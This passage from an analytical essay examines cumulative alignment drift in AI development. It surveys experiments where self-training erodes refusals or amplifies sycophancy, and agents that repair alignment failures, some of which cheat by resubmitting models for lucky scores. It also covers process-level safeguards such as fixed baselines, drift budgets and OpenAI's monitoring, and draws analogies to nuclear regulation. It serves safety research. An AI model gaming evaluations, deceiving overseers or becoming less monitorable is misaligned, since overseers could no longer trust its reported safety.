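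In two of the training methods, every cycle restarted from the original model, so only text passed from one generation to the next. With supervised fine-tuning on chat answers, traits usually persisted or decayed, and with enough data the bliss trait lasted at least 20 cycles without growing. Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents, as a small-scale stand-in for pretraining on web text written by earlier models. Only 12 of 270 of these trials showed amplification.

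The rare cases of growth often disappeared when the experiment was repeated or slightly changed. Optimism about luck grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but fell nearly to zero by the sixth cycle when that model learned from 26. None of ten repeats of the 24-example run with new random seeds reproduced the growth, while five of ten repeats of a sycophancy run did. When the researchers also retrained the first model, the growth disappeared. In the document trials, growth survived some changes of settings, so it was not purely due to chance.

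Traits that grew also tended to ruin the model. One model that scored close to the maximum for optimism about luck was producing mostly emojis. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural deterrent, since a developer would notice it. But the self-distilled models lost their refusals and kept their mathematical ability, so a developer can't count on this kind of warning.

Preference training, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, gave a different result. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, as if users always liked the newer version better. When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, the luck and bliss traits grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs until the model expressed the trait in an extreme form. Answers usually stayed coherent, although sentences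 became much shorter in the case the researchers examined most closely.

When every cycle restarted from the original model, most of the growth disappeared. The trait still grew in one setup, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, but it stopped growing after the second cycle.

These experiments used small datasets, only 12 test questions per trait, and models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Roe and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold with the larger and more varied data that frontier companies use.

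### Carried weights and a moving target

The most important difference between the two papers is probably what carries over from one round to the next. With a fresh start, only the text carries over, and it is an imperfect copy of the model that wrote it. Suppose each new model picks up 90 percent of its predecessor's deviation from the original, and training then adds one point. The deviation levels off at 10 points, where copying loses as much as training adds. If the weights carry over and keep the whole deviation, it reaches 50 points after 50 rounds and continues to grow. A fresh start therefore limits drift much as correction toward a fixed baseline does.

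However, continuing training from the previous weights does not cause drift on its own. The self-distillation runs that used the original answers or a permanent teacher also did this, and compliance did not rise in either case.

| Experiment | Weights at the start of each round | What training aims at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, original answers | Previous round's | The same 20 safe answers | Compliance fell slightly |
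| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, permanent teacher | Previous round's | The original model with extra text | No rise |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, recursive | Previous round's | The latest model with extra text | Steep rise |
| Roe and colleagues, chat answers and documents | Original model's | The latest model's text | Traits mostly persisted or decayed |
| Roe and colleagues, preference training, restarted | Original model's | The latest model's answers over the original's | Mostly no growth |
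| Roe and colleagues, preference training, continued | Previous round's | The latest model's answers over the original's | Reliable growth |

Models changed most reliably when each round started from the previous round's weights and the training target changed along with them. This comparison draws on separate experiments on different traits, so it is suggestive at best. A self-distillation run that reset the student's weights every round would test it more directly.

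Preference training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Roe and colleagues used the checkpoint at the start of each cycle as the reference, a *rolling baseline* that each new version replaces. Like a tolerance on single decisions, the penalty therefore limited the size of each step but not the total drift.

Other differences could matter too. Self-distillation passes on the teacher's full probabilities, including shifts too small to change any word, whereas Roe and colleagues' fine-tuning passed on only finished text. The two papers also measured different behaviors, and a refusal that depends on an answer's first few words may be easier to erode than a style that runs through the whole answer.

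Even when each generation starts from a new base model, earlier models can influence it through the training data. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, fine-tuned a new base model in each of 20 generations on a growing pool of text by people and by earlier models. With one collection of tweets, quality and variety barely changed when models wrote a sixteenth of each generation's new posts. As the models' share increased, up to about half, both fell further. In a separate experiment, political bias grew, shrank or reversed depending on the political leaning of the human posts.

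When a company restarts training, how much drift it removes therefore depends on what it resets. Going back to the base model, as OpenAI hopes to do after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, discards the changes that later reinforcement learning made to the weights. In the invented cycle, returning to the first checkpoint would not undo the rubric edits, bring back the missing refusal test or remove the model-written demonstrations. Someone would have to reverse those changes separately. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many cycles of preference training build on one another, which would help with drift in the weights but not in the materials used to train and test the model.

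### What a model's own labels reinforce

Agents may well let a model label its own training data, because this is cheap and needs few people. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. In one, the model answers a question three times and then learns from the answer it gave the highest probability. They applied the methods to 108 deliberately misaligned versions of open-weight models. Each model went through only one round, so the results show the direction of change in a single round but not whether the change would build up over many.

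Whether a fault grew or shrank depended on the fault. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell in 63 percent of runs. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly, fell in 72 percent. Sycophancy usually rose, and fell in only 25 percent. Africa and Mani suggest that flattery follows a stable formula, so a flattering model's answers tend to agree with one another, whereas tricks for gaming a score vary from one answer to the next.

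A control experiment suggests that choosing among answers, or polishing them, strengthens sycophancy. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average when a model learned from a single answer of its own to each question, but rose by 7.8 points when it learned from revised drafts. Similarly, the reviewers in the earlier example created a bias by rejecting more changes of one kind. The evidence is tentative, because Africa and Mani report a statistically significant difference from the control for only one method.

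Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points on average in the base versions of Llama, but had almost no average effect on the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani note that earlier work found benefits from similar methods in ordinary models, whose answers were usually not sycophantic to begin with. Consistency training may therefore strengthen whichever stable habit the model already has.

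Harmful compliance increased as a side effect in 489 of 494 runs. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures harmful compliance from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113. This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models started so close to zero that few could have scored lower. It still suggests that different methods of self-training can all weaken refusals, so their small effects could add up.

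A model's outputs may also pass on habits that no reader could detect in them, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) call *subliminal learning*. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe it, a student model can acquire a teacher's trait, such as a preference for owls, from seemingly unrelated material like number sequences or code. The 2,000 model-written demonstrations in the invented cycle could pass on a habit this way.

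It is unclear how often to expect this. The teacher must already have the trait, so subliminal learning can spread a trait but doesn't explain where it came from. The effect may also be hard to produce. Africa and Mani left it out of their study because they could not induce it reliably across models and datasets.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and successive releases

Most of these experiments train a model on its own outputs or its predecessor's. Clymer and colleagues, who proposed the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, instead fine-tuned two models on Alpaca-GPT4, a general collection of instructions and answers that neither favours nor opposes misaligned behaviour. They then gave the models scenarios, written as emails, in which a model could either obey the law or protect itself.

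Llama 3 70B hardly changed. GPT-4o mini chose the misaligned option more often at first, then less often as training continued. Steady drift would not produce this rise and fall. Clymer and colleagues could not explain why the two models differed. The test also used only one dataset, so it shows little about a long series of different changes.

Comparing successive commercial models comes closer to real development, because each release results from many different decisions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models, and later their successors, on the same 726 prompts. Professional red teamers wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers, and half of the prompts included images. Annotators gave more than 82,000 ratings of the replies.

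Ford and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, and more often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 than against Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the Pixtral and Qwen families, they report that attacks succeeded less often against the newer models. The sizes of these changes are unreliable because the paper's summary figures don't match its success rates for individual models. Based on the individual rates, the two Qwen models barely differ.

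The study benefited from a fixed baseline because it used the same prompts both times. But the researchers had access to the models only through their public interfaces, so they could not separate cumulative drift from deliberate change. For example, the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often than their predecessors, which their developers may have intended. The changes went in different directions, which is evidence against the idea that each new generation is bound to be less safe than the last.

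### Agents that repair alignment failures

Automation can also correct unwanted tendencies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to prompts designed to get around refusals. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel on a small open-weight model for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked its scores on three to five safety benchmarks and tried again. A method did not count if it clearly reduced the model's general ability.

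For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains held up in simulated multi-turn conversations, and methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A company that monitored drift with a single test could have the same problem, because its agents might learn to improve the score without correcting the behaviour.

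Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and because the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

About three-quarters of the agents' methods trained the model partly on its own outputs. Self-training had eroded refusals in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment, but these agents directed it toward behaviour that several benchmarks measured. Whether self-training causes or corrects drift seems to depend on what guides it.

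Another experiment in the study was closer to building a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data, and it had to address all ten problems together without making any of them significantly worse. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint's alignment score on an automated audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet's search was guided by the same audit, so the 65 percent is probably somewhat too high.

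These results make strong automated correction plausible, at least for problems that someone has already identified and can measure. Better repair would not fix the part of cumulative drift that no test covers. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The improvements would need to survive it if repair came before the end of post-training.

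Agents that repair models can also distort the measurements. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), though none of the reported methods depended on it. In two-thirds of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. One lucky score does little damage, but regularly keeping the best of several noisy scores will overstate how safe the models are, and a company may then stop correcting them too early.

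### Testing a mixture of decisions

Each controlled experiment on drift tests a single operation, applied once or repeatedly. Real development combines many kinds of decisions, including data filtering, rubric changes, test removal and checkpoint choice. One kind might undo or amplify the effects of another, and an experiment with only one kind can't show which.

Both main papers suggest small steps toward a mixture. Roe and colleagues propose alternating preference training with fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset, to counter slow drift that the usual penalty may miss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask whether a model's refusals would erode if developers applied self-distillation to programming tasks chosen to improve its programming. That test would be closer to how a company might use the method.

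A fuller test could use a small model and cover four kinds of decision: data, rubrics, evaluation and checkpoints. For each kind, agents would make the decisions in some runs, and the original settings would stay in place in others. Covering every combination would take 16 versions, or 80 runs if each version were trained with five random seeds. Suppose agents' data decisions and rubric decisions each lowered refusals by one point on their own, but lowered them by five points together. Testing each kind separately would miss the extra three points, which would come from the combination.

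The agents would need to make their decisions again in every run, because replaying an old log would miss indirect effects, such as those of deleting the refusal test. Half of the runs could restart from the original weights after each cycle while keeping the edited data and rubrics. Comparing them with runs that continued from the latest weights would show whether the protection Roe and colleagues found remains when everything except the weights carries over.

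## Criteria that apply to the whole process

In an experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a Qwen3 model lost nearly all its refusals over 120 small updates. Comparing the original model with the final one would have revealed the loss at once, and a company could require that comparison. Such a rule would be a *process-level criterion*, one that depends on a whole series of decisions, for example on their total effect, number, rate or common origin.

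In the invented cycle of 1,000 decisions over six weeks, the main kinds might take these forms:

| Criterion | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a fixed baseline | Test the latest model against the one that started the cycle, and stop if refusals have moved by more than three points |
| Drift budget | Allow five points of total change, which only a human review can renew |
| Limit on number, rate or share | Allow 200 automated decisions between human reviews, 30 a day, and no more than half from any one model |
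| Scheduled review | Every two weeks, examine the model, data, tests and rubrics together |
| Random deep audit | Pick a stretch of decisions by lot, reconstruct the reasons for them and retrain the model without them |

### Fixed and rolling baselines

A *fixed baseline* is a reference model or specification that stays the same while developers compare successors with it. It helps them detect accumulated changes that are too small to measure one decision at a time. Suppose every decision lowers a model's refusal rate by 0.02 points, and a single measurement of that rate has a standard deviation of 1 point. Measurement noise would hide the effect of one decision, but after 200 decisions the rate would be 4 points below the baseline, which is large enough to detect.

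The company could look for this bias one decision at a time, by training a model with and without each decision. Using the same random seed and test prompts for both models would cancel some of the noise, so suppose that each comparison also has a noise of 1 point. Averaging n comparisons reduces the noise to 1/√n. For the bias to stand out, it should be at least twice the noise:

0.02 ≥ 2/√n, so n ≥ 10,000.

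The company would therefore need about 10,000 comparisons, or 20,000 training runs, and the cycle contains only 1,000 decisions.

Now suppose the company compares its latest model with the starting model. After n decisions, the refusal rate has fallen by 0.02n points. These two models have too little in common for a shared seed to help, so the noise of both measurements counts, which makes √2, or about 1.4 points. The same standard gives

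0.02n ≥ 2√2, so n ≥ 141.

After about 140 decisions, in the first week of the cycle, testing only two existing models gives an even chance that the measured fall will pass the alarm level of 2.8 points, because bias accumulates in the model over all the decisions while noise enters only with the two tests. After 250 decisions, the chance of missing the fall is only about 6 percent.

A rolling baseline, which compares each version only with the one before, loses this advantage. Suppose the company approves a new version after every 25 decisions, and the true refusal rate falls by half a point each time, well below the alarm level. After 40 versions, the rate has fallen by 20 points. The company has seen about two alarms, when noise alone would have produced one, and staff would probably dismiss both.

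The company could still recover the total change from its records. If it tested every version once on the same prompts, the 40 small differences add up exactly to the difference between the first score and the last. But this fails if someone changes the test along the way. For example, if the company dropped the noisy refusal test in week two, it would have no later refusal scores to add.

Keeping the old model is better than keeping only its scores. If researchers invent a better test of honesty next year, they can give it to both the old and new models and measure a change that nobody looked for at the time. The same judge should score both, because a stricter judge could give the new model lower scores even if it is no worse.

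A baseline can also be fixed for too short a time. If every six-week cycle starts with a new baseline and permits three points of change, the refusal rate could move by 26 points in a year without breaking the rule. At least one reference model needs to stay the same across many cycles.

Some of the difference over such a period will be intended. A company that wants its model to answer medical questions more freely should write down in advance how large a change it expects. If it planned for eight points and measures twelve, it needs to explain the other four. A written specification could serve as the baseline instead, and would make it easier to tell intended changes from drift. However, if each new model judges whether its successor meets the specification, a different judge will apply the same text each time.

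### SAHOO's drift measure

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tested a monitor that measures drift from the initial model.

The experiment ran Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, on 189 tasks divided equally among programming, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. In each of up to 20 cycles, the model answered a task, the framework scored the answer, and the scores went into a prompt for a better answer.

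The drift score, called the Goal Drift Index, compares the current answer with the first one in four ways:

GDI = 0.38 · semantic + 0.29 · distributional + 0.21 · structural + 0.12 · lexical.

The semantic part measures the distance between numerical representations of the two answers' meanings. The distributional part compares the range of recent answers with the original range. The structural part covers features such as length and lists, and the lexical part covers vocabulary. Each part is scored from 0 (no change) to 1.

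Sahoo and colleagues calibrated the weights and the threshold on 18 tasks, using human judgements of which answers had drifted. The method allows a different threshold for each type of task, but they report 0.44 for all three. A run stopped if the index passed the threshold, if an answer broke all its explicit constraints, if quality seemed too likely to fall back, or if quality had barely changed for three cycles.

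Average quality rose by 18.3 percent in programming, 16.8 percent in mathematics and 3.8 percent in truthfulness. The average index rose at first, levelled off after three to five cycles, and stayed below the threshold in all three areas. Since most of the useful gains came early, Sahoo and colleagues suggest limiting the process to five to seven cycles.

The truthfulness results give a reason to doubt the index, which is a general measure of change. Truthfulness answers broke explicit constraints 170 times, mostly by making things up, while answers in the other two areas broke none. Yet the average index was 0.35 for truthfulness and 0.32 to 0.33 for the others, so it hardly separated them, and the specific checks did much better.

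This is partly because the index measures how much an answer has changed, not whether the values it expresses have changed. Correcting a wrong program can require rewriting most of it, which raises the index even though nothing undesirable has happened. But an answer that drops one warning about dosage may score close to zero.

The experiment is also less like AI development than the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in its title suggests, because the improvement came from prompts and the model's weights never changed. It shows that a company can run a fixed-baseline monitor automatically, but provides little evidence about drift from one trained model to the next.

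The results from Sahoo and colleagues also don't show that the monitor prevented drift, because they did no comparison run without safeguards. They expect that unmonitored improvement would have drifted more, but they didn't measure it. They also report contradictory convergence rates, 27.5 percent of tasks in one place and 91.5 percent in another. Their count of 173 out of 189 fits only the second figure.

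They acknowledge two further limits of any fixed baseline. If the initial model is already misaligned, the monitor measures distance from a bad starting point. A system designed to evade the monitor might also succeed.

### Drift budgets

Under a drift budget, each decision uses part of a fixed allowance for total measured change, and only a human review can renew the allowance. The closest precedent is differential privacy, a mathematical method that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member.

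The publisher adds random noise to each figure before releasing it. The release has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(result from D′ is in S).

With ε = 0.01, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most about 1 percent. Someone who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether that person was in the data.

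Suppose a hospital releases 1,000 such figures about the same patients. Under the rule of *basic composition*, the losses add up to at most 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. This bound is proven but weak, because it allows a set of results to be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely with a patient's record as without it.

*Advanced composition*, which Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published in 2010, gives a much better limit for k releases:

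total ε = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1).

Here δ is a small probability added to the right-hand side of the definition, which roughly allows for rare cases outside the limit. If δ is one in a million, the terms are about 1.66 and 0.10, which add up to about 1.8, and the factor falls from 22,000 to about six.

The two terms correspond to the spread and the bias in the arithmetic of drift. A single release may be evidence for or against a patient's presence, so the losses partly cancel, and their spread grows only with the square root of k. The definition limits their bias to about ε², or 0.0001, per release, which adds up to at most about 0.1 after 1,000 releases. These limits hold even if someone chooses each new question after seeing the previous answers.

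The hospital can therefore set a budget, subtract from it before each release, and stop answering when nothing is left. It doesn't have to test whether anyone has lost privacy.

There is no such proof for a drift budget. The hospital knows the largest possible loss from a release because it chose how much noise to add, and that limit holds for every dataset and every result. A developer cannot prove that a rubric edit will shift every behaviour by at most 0.01, and can only estimate the shift on particular tests. Behaviour outside those tests may have moved by any amount.

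If a company knew an upper limit for the size of every step, it could easily add those limits to get an upper limit for the total drift, because the total distance between two models can't exceed the sum of the steps between them.

A company usually has only a noisy estimate from a trial of one decision by itself. The reworded rubric might change refusals by 0.02 points in a trial, but by much more after other agents have changed the training data.

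Applying advanced composition here would be even riskier, because the average effect of a development decision may not be close to zero. Suppose a company limits each decision to a shift of 0.02 points and assumes that the effects cancel as privacy losses do. It would expect a total shift of about 0.6 points after 1,000 decisions. If reviewers approve changes in one direction more readily, or if the same model's tendencies influence every decision, the total could be as large as 20 points.

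If the company subtracted the measured size of each change from the budget, measurement noise would also use up the budget. With a noise of 1 point per measurement, a decision that changed nothing would still use about 0.8 points on average, so a five-point budget would run out after six or seven such decisions.

A workable version would set prices for types of decision and check them against a fixed baseline. The company could estimate the prices by training models with and without large batches of each type. For example, a cycle might contain:

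- 900 routine data and settings changes at 0.002 points each, or 1.8 points;
- 90 rubric edits at 0.02 points each, also 1.8 points;
- 10 batches of model-written training examples at 0.1 points each, or 1 point.

The ledger would show 4.6 points of estimated drift out of an allowed five. If comparing the latest model with the starting one shows a shift of three points, the estimates were cautious enough. If it shows a shift of eight, either the estimates are too low or the decisions are interacting, and agents should stop until people have found out which. The ledger limits how much estimated drift can build up between comparisons, but the company has no good reason to trust it without them.

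Each important behaviour needs its own drift budget, because otherwise a gain in honesty could offset a loss of caution. The people who renew a budget should also see the total drift since the first baseline. A five-point budget renewed three times permits 20 points of drift, and a reviewer who sees only the latest five might approve every renewal.

### Limits on number, rate and share

A limit on how many decisions agents can make between human reviews works without measuring the model's values, so it also restrains changes that no test covers. With a limit of 200 decisions, a bias of 0.02 points per decision can lower the refusal rate by about four points before people look at the model again. The limit doesn't reveal the bias and does little against a single very large change, but it keeps small changes from accumulating indefinitely.

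The rate of decisions matters because people need time to notice a fault. At the invented company, agents make about 24 decisions a day. If a fault goes unnoticed for ten days, they will have made about 240 later decisions, many of which may depend on it. If they worked ten times as fast, they would have made about 2,400.

Limiting the share of decisions that any one model makes can reduce the drift that comes from their common origin. Suppose each model has a bias that typically shifts each of its decisions by 0.01 points, in a direction that differs from model to model. If one model makes all 1,000 decisions, the typical total drift is 10 points. If four models with unrelated biases make 250 decisions each, each model typically contributes 2.5 points, but these contributions partly cancel, so the typical total is 5 points. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because different companies'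 models make many of the same mistakes.

All these limits depend on how the company counts decisions. Replacing 2,000 human-written demonstrations could count as one decision or 2,000, so it makes sense to count the training examples, test items and rubric lines that agents change as well as the requests they carry out.

### Scheduled reviews and random audits

A scheduled review takes place whether or not anything has set off an alarm. In the invented cycle, reviewers would compare the current data, tests, rubrics and permissions, as well as the models, with those on the first day. They could then find the missing refusal test, which can't produce a bad score if nobody runs it but would be on a list of every test removed since the start. They would see the new rubric wording next to it in the list of changes and might wonder how the two interact.

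Sahoo and colleagues recommend that people review the records of a self-improving system every 10 to 20 cycles. A fixed number of cycles or decisions is probably a better interval than a fixed number of weeks, because agents may get much faster between reviews.

A random deep audit covers fewer decisions but examines them more thoroughly. Auditors pick a random stretch of decisions, read the agents' reasons, and train models with and without those decisions to see whether they push in a common direction. The random choice prevents anyone from saving doubtful changes for a time when they expect no audit. This method is well suited to detecting cumulative drift, because a bias that runs through most decisions will be present in almost any stretch. However, it will probably miss a single disastrous decision, since one audit of 50 decisions out of 1,000 has only about a 5 percent chance of including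 it.

Auditors also have to choose how many consecutive decisions to review. Agents dropped the refusal test in week two and changed the rubric in week four, about 330 decisions later, so no stretch of 50 decisions could contain both. A random stretch of 500 would contain both about a third of the time. A better way to find such pairs is to pick one decision at random and review every later decision that involves the same test, dataset or rubric.

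### What developers do now

OpenAI's September guidelines call for safety documentation that covers an entire training run. A run contains many smaller choices, so the documentation covers more than single decisions, though not the whole process. Ideally, it would amount to a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

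The Indian Express reports a recommendation that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. This works much like a limit on drift in a single trait. Because the threshold applies to the model's current behaviour, however many decisions produced it, it can detect accumulated drift, but only in the trait it covers and only after that trait has passed the threshold.

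In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise earlier work on AI safety cases for treating the stages of development separately. Much of that work argues that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests have found nothing wrong. In aerospace, engineers base the argument that an aircraft is safe on decisions made throughout its development as well as on test results. A safety case in industries like aerospace normally covers a system from the start of development until its retirement.

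They object in particular to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because evaluating each part separately misses how the parts affect one another. This resembles the objection to decision-level criteria, but applies to a few large stages instead of 1,000 small choices. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the criticism by bringing safety cases into training. However, a separate case for each run could still allow the same kind of drift from run to run, unless each case included a comparison with a model from before the earlier runs.

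Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believe. OpenAI has made this somewhat less likely by enforcing safety cases through its computer systems. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), researchers must link every research job that involves agents to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room gives each job an identification number and checks that the job still has permission each time the job requests output from a model. Staff or automatic monitors can stop any job's output within 35 seconds.

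Control Room is closer to a decision-level rule, because it permits or stops each job separately. A thousand permitted jobs could still add up to an unwanted change. But the same identification numbers would let the company count how many jobs had run under one safety case and require a new review after a certain number.

OpenAI's monitoring has a similar gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automatic investigators. The investigators examine an agent's full sequence of actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, so they could catch a harmful combination of steps by one agent, but probably not a small loss of caution spread over the work of a thousand agents.

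In the same post, OpenAI commits to stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This could expose drift early if staff use the same tests and the same reference model each time. If each check only establishes that the model is good enough to continue, a slow decline can go unnoticed until the model is close to failing.

The reviews between research, internal use and public release are better placed to catch accumulated change because reviewers consider the whole model and ask whether its safeguards, taken together, are sufficient for its abilities and access. But reviewers can answer this without knowing how the model has changed, so a model slightly worse than its predecessor could pass, and so could the next. GPT-6.1 Astra stood out partly because it was more deceptive than the model just before it. Comparing each model with the previous one works for a large jump but could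 miss the same change spread over ten releases.

Drift in a model's values would also matter more as the model moves through these stages. During training, OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Later it relies more on the alignment itself. In internal use, staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. A small loss of restraint that did no harm inside an isolated training system could have consequences once the model has this access.

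OpenAI also evaluates *monitorability*, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is particularly worth measuring against a fixed baseline, because if each successor revealed slightly less about its intentions, every other form of monitoring would gradually get worse, and a drop in alerts might look like an improvement.

After release, the process relies on scheduled review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessments during development and after deployment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, the company has committed to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports for its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new connections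 to other systems increase the risk. A gradual loss of caution might not meet either condition, so it could go unexamined until the scheduled reassessment. At the invented company's pace, agents would make more than 4,000 decisions in six months.

Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers its models pose, could serve a similar purpose. They would show accumulated change if Anthropic repeated the same measurements in each report, but not if it only made a new argument each time that present risk is acceptable.

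Anthropic's model cards come closer to using a fixed baseline, because successive cards score some of the same older models again, on the same tests as the new model. The longer an old model stays in the comparison, the more drift this can reveal. If each card covers only the last few releases, the baseline still moves forward, but more slowly.

A company can't limit the number or share of automated decisions without counting them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics of automation in four groups. Experimental metrics come from controlled tests, such as tests of how well oversight systems work. Survey metrics are based on what staff report, for example about their productivity. Operational metrics track research as it happens, including how researchers spend their time. Organisational metrics include how much of the research budget goes to equipment instead of staff.

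No single metric would be enough. Benchmarks, for instance, can show what a model is able to do without showing how much work a company has handed over to it. The proposed metrics would also measure how automation affects oversight, about which there is little data so far. Some figures may be too sensitive to publish, so companies might share them only with governments or outside auditors.

Anthropic's index, which put the share of work led by Claude at 26 percent in August, is already a measure of this kind. As the share rises, any bias in Claude's choices has more opportunities to add up, but the index doesn't show whether such a bias exists. To check for one, Anthropic would have to record the index alongside each new model's distance from a fixed baseline. If the distance grew faster as Claude's share rose, that would be a reason to look for a common cause, although deliberate changes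 could produce the same pattern.

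## How other fields regulate accumulated small changes

Since 1962, a rule called 10 CFR 50.59 has allowed US reactor operators to make some changes to their plants without asking a regulator. Of the rules discussed here, it most closely resembles a decision-level criterion for AI agents. Regulators of medicines, medical devices and construction projects have also had to decide how to handle small changes that add up.

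### Nuclear power: a tenth of the remaining margin

Until 1999, a US nuclear plant operator needed approval for any change that might make an accident more likely or more harmful, however slightly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission relaxed this standard in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), arguing that a strict reading burdened the industry without clearly improving safety. The current rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires approval for a change that causes "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. It also requires approval for a change that, for example, makes a new type of accident possible or alters a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material.

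Under NRC's definition of a "minimal" increase in consequences, a change may raise the calculated radiation dose from an accident by at most 10 percent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, included the same test in the final draft of its guidance, NEI 96-07 (NEI, 2000). NRC endorsed the finished version that November in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). A draft appendix by NEI (2011) repeats the test for newer reactor designs.

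Each change starts from the dose that the previous one left, so the permitted increase shrinks. If the margin starts at M, n changes that each use their full allowance leave a margin of M × 0.9ⁿ. For example, if the calculated thyroid dose at the edge of the site is 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 300 rem, M is 250 rem.

| Changes at the full 10 percent | Calculated dose | Share of the original margin used |
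|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 rem | 0 percent |
| 1 | 75 rem | 10 percent |
| 5 | 152 rem | 41 percent |
| 10 | 213 rem | 65 percent |
| 22 | 275 rem | 90 percent |

After 22 changes, about 90 percent of the margin is gone. The dose is still below the limit, and none of the changes needed approval under this test.

A second cap would stop many such series early. NRC's reviewers use lower guideline values for accidents that are more likely than the worst ones, and a change that would raise the dose above the guideline needs approval. The guideline for a fuel-handling accident is 75 rem, so a plant that started at 50 rem could make only one full-sized change. The series of 22 changes is possible where the guideline equals the legal limit, as it does for a steam generator tube rupture when the coolant already contains unusually high levels of iodine.

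NRC's own advisers disagreed about whether this was enough. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), supported issuing the rule but found the 10 percent figure insufficiently justified and wanted NRC to explain how frequent use of the allowance would leave adequate margins. Some members thought the guideline values already ensured this, and some thought the worry about 10 percent was exaggerated. One member, Graham Wallis, objected that repeated cuts of any percentage eventually reduce a margin to practically nothing. If the purpose was to let plants approach the limits gradually, he wrote, NRC should perhaps admit it. He added that margins exist because predictions are uncertain, and that he knew of no argument that the uncertainty had shrunk.

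Wallis was right about the margin, but the rule still limits cumulative change better than a fixed tolerance per change, because the largest step it allows shrinks as the total approaches a fixed limit. Suppose the company in the invented cycle set a floor of 80 percent for refusals of dangerous requests and applied the 10 percent rule. Its model starts at 91 percent, and each decision lowers refusals by 0.02 points. Every decision would pass until only 0.2 points of margin remained, after 540 decisions. The rule would then block further decisions of that size, so the company would lose almost all its margin but stay above the floor, provided that it could measure effects of 0.02 points. A fixed tolerance of half a point per decision would let refusals fall to 71 percent by the end of the cycle.

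Other tests in the NEI draft lack this protection because the percentage increase they allow doesn't shrink as the plant becomes less safe. An operator that calculates the frequency of an accident may raise it by 10 percent per change. Each increase is a percentage of the latest frequency, so 22 of them would make the accident about eight times as frequent. A change may also double the likelihood that a component malfunctions, so ten changes could multiply it by 1,024. Other requirements would probably stop these increases earlier. For example, a change may not reduce the plant's redundancy or move an accident into a more frequent category.

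The NRC and NEI also accept that an increase too small to distinguish from uncertainty need not count as an increase. This repeats the mistake of the self-torturer, who ignores each increase in pain because it is too small to notice, even though the increases add up to severe pain.

### What reactor operators measure against

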